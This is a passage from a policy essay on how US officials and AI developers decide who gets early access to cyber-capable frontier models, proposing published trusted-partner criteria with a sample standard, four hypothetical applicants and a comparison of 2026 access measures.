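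Officials may also simply choose badly. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA, the agency that works most directly with hospitals and utilities, was absent from the administration's new AI security project. But Trump's order gives CISA a formal role in the testing framework, so its knowledge may still reach the people who pick partners.

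Early access can help established companies stay ahead. If two firms sell security software and only one has Heron for its first month, that firm can improve its product and sign long contracts before the other gets access. A month's lead is modest, but Just Security notes that Trump's order sets no limit on how long partners may keep a model to themselves. The order also has officials design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group, so the companies that gain most from restricted early access help write the rules for it. Developers can create the same advantage when they choose early customers without the government, as Anthropic did in April, although a rejected firm could then go to a competing developer.

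On balance, there is a good case for officials to decide a few exceptional applications and to tell developers which kinds of organisation they have overlooked. The case for letting officials approve every early customer in private is much weaker, because almost all of the benefits would remain if the criteria were published.

### Published criteria for trusted partners

The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the qualifications for trusted-partner status after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be "function-based", depending on what an organisation does rather than its size, fame or government connections. Plausible examples would be running a water system for more than 10,000 people, maintaining software that controls hospital equipment, or repairing widely used open-source programs.

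NIST is a reasonable choice because it routinely publishes drafts and invites comments, so a rural hospital association could object before a bad criterion took effect. The NSA and CISA could contribute what they know about threats without having to name the organisations at risk. NIST's independence is limited, however, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic.

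An organisation's function alone would not determine whether it gets a place among a developer's early partners. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems. If a developer could support 200 early partners and gave every place to a hospital, only 1 in 30 hospitals would get one. NIST would have to add a way to choose among equally eligible organisations, such as priority for suppliers that serve many hospitals, followed by a lottery. Lobbying could not influence the result of a lottery, though a lottery may look frivolous for a security programme.

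The criteria would also need security conditions, because an organisation with a useful function is not necessarily trustworthy. A water company whose stolen passwords are for sale online, for example, should not receive a powerful hacking tool, even if it supplies many people. The White House would also have to commit to following the criteria, since the order creates no rights that a qualified applicant could enforce in court.

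### A sample standard and four applicants

The simple rule for Heron, under which a hospital names a responsible officer and keeps a log, would need more detail in practice. A fuller version might have these terms:

1. They apply to every model that breaks into more than 15 of the 50 imitation networks, and any organisation that meets them may use the model's security functions.
2. The applicant proves its legal identity, discloses anyone who owns more than a quarter of it, and names a responsible officer. Each user has a personal account.
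3. The applicant installs urgent security repairs within 14 days and has passed an outside security check in the past year.
4. The applicant logs every request, keeps the log for a year, and reports suspected misuse to the developer within 24 hours.
5. The applicant examines only systems that it owns or has written permission to test. It reports flaws in other people's software to the makers.
6. An applicant that cannot meet the security and logging terms may use the model through a shared service that does.
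7. The developer decides within ten working days and gives written reasons for any refusal. An independent panel decides appeals within 15 more.
8. An official may block an applicant on secret evidence for 30 days. To extend the block, the official must show the evidence to a panel member with security clearance.
9. The terms lapse after six months unless NIST renews them, or sooner if an open-weight model breaks into more than 15 of the networks.

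The last term ties the restriction to its purpose. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, keeping Heron from a hospital mainly hurts the hospital. Six months seems about right, given AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability.

| Applicant | Identity | Security | Logging | Defensive purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets for its own systems only | Access to test its own systems |
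| Alder Creek | Meets | Falls short | Falls short | Meets | Access through a shared service |
| Canadian power company | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets | Access, if export law allows |
| Security start-up | Meets, after disclosing an investor | No outside check yet | Meets | Needs each client's permission | Refusal, with a clear way to qualify |

The bank has hundreds of security staff and meets almost every requirement. Its one difficulty is that it also wants to examine 400 suppliers, whose weaknesses could put the bank at risk, and it needs their written permission to do so. The bank will dislike this, but a rule that let customers probe other companies' networks without consent would be hard to distinguish from permission to hack.

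Alder Creek can prove its identity and wants only to check its own systems. But it has never paid for an outside security check, has no logging system, and can't make urgent repairs to some of its medical equipment without the manufacturer's help. This neutral standard would exclude the hospital, just as the official's list of 30 names did, if it had no clause on shared services. That clause would let a state hospital association run Heron for dozens of small members and share the cost. The drug safety statute protects rural pharmacies for much the same reason.

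The Canadian power company discloses that a provincial government owns it. None of the terms depends on nationality, and American customers would benefit if the company had better security, because the two countries' grids connect. In 1965 a badly set relay at an Ontario power station blacked out much of the north-eastern United States. Officials could still have legitimate concerns, since American inspectors cannot freely enter a Canadian control room. Keeping the model on the developer's computers would reduce that problem, because the developer could cut off access at any time.

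Current policy points the other way. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. People briefed on the August framework told Axios that it did not make clear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. A state-owned utility would find it especially hard to tell whether it qualified.

The start-up is eight months old, has five employees, and tests clients' defences by attacking them. A foreign venture fund owns 30% of it. Disclosing that stake does not disqualify the company, but it gives officials a chance to object. The harder problem is that only the client's consent distinguishes the company's ordinary work from crime, and a criminal could invent a client. The developer should contact each client using contact details it has found independently, and confirm that the client controls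 the systems to be tested.

For now the start-up fails the standard because nobody has checked its own security. The refusal letter gives that reason, so the company can arrange a check and apply again. If an official had drawn up a private list instead, the official would probably never have heard of the company, and the company would not have known what to fix.

### The 2026 measures

The six questions give different results for the four main American measures.

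| Question | 30-day window | Trusted-partner list | Foreign-national ban | GPT-5.6 Sol approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment for all in the same position? | Yes, for developers that take part | Unknown | All foreign users alike, but only one developer | Unknown |
| Published beforehand? | Yes, except the threshold | No | No | No |
| Measured risk? | Yes, a cyber benchmark | For the model; unknown for partners | A reported bypass, whose importance Anthropic disputed | OpenAI's tests of the model; nothing public about customers |
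| Reasons and appeal? | No formal appeal | None public | No details; a lawsuit was possible | None public |
| Set end? | 30 days at most | No | No; lifted after 18 days | No; ended after 13 days |
| Who applies it? | The NSA director decides coverage | Developers and officials together | Commerce ordered it; Anthropic carried it out | OpenAI, after government feedback |

The 30-day window is mostly a standard because it applies in the same way to every participating developer with a covered model, has a limit, and does not select customers. Its main fault is that the threshold is classified. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) reasonably warns that the reviews and the partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations". Just Security's separate complaint about open-ended access for partners would be resolved by a fixed limit on how long they have access, without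 any change to the window.

The trusted-partner list is a choice of customers, because a utility cannot meet conditions it is not allowed to read, or show that officials misapplied them. Trump's order does give the programme a purpose, strengthening the security of critical infrastructure, and developers have to agree to each partner. The unpublished framework might also contain sensible criteria. If the White House published criteria like those the Federation of American Scientists wants and added a way to appeal, the same list could become the product of a standard within a few months.

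The ban on foreign nationals is harder to classify. At first it named no customers and treated every foreign user the same, so in one respect it was more general than the other measures. Its supporters could also argue that export law routinely sorts people by nationality, and that officials who fear an immediate attack cannot wait for public comments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues instead that decisions about access are being quietly moved out of open politics. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that the government had withdrawn the models from foreign users "arbitrarily and abruptly", and that this undercut its own programme to sell American AI to allies.

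Ball's criticism is convincing because the ban matched the risk poorly. Nationality is a poor predictor of whether a person will exploit a bypass, and the order covered only one developer, although Anthropic found that competitors' models could do the same things. The ban was a general rule in form, but it became a choice of customers two weeks later, when the government exempted selected partners.

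If OpenAI's account to reporters is right, the approvals for GPT-5.6 Sol are the clearest case of choosing customers. No public criterion explains who got the model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) argues that this kind of approval gives the government control over distribution without legislation. The White House denies that it approves releases. If officials only read the names OpenAI shared and never objected to any, the approvals were closer to a notification. OpenAI or the White House could settle much of the dispute by disclosing how many names officials rejected and why, without identifying any customers.
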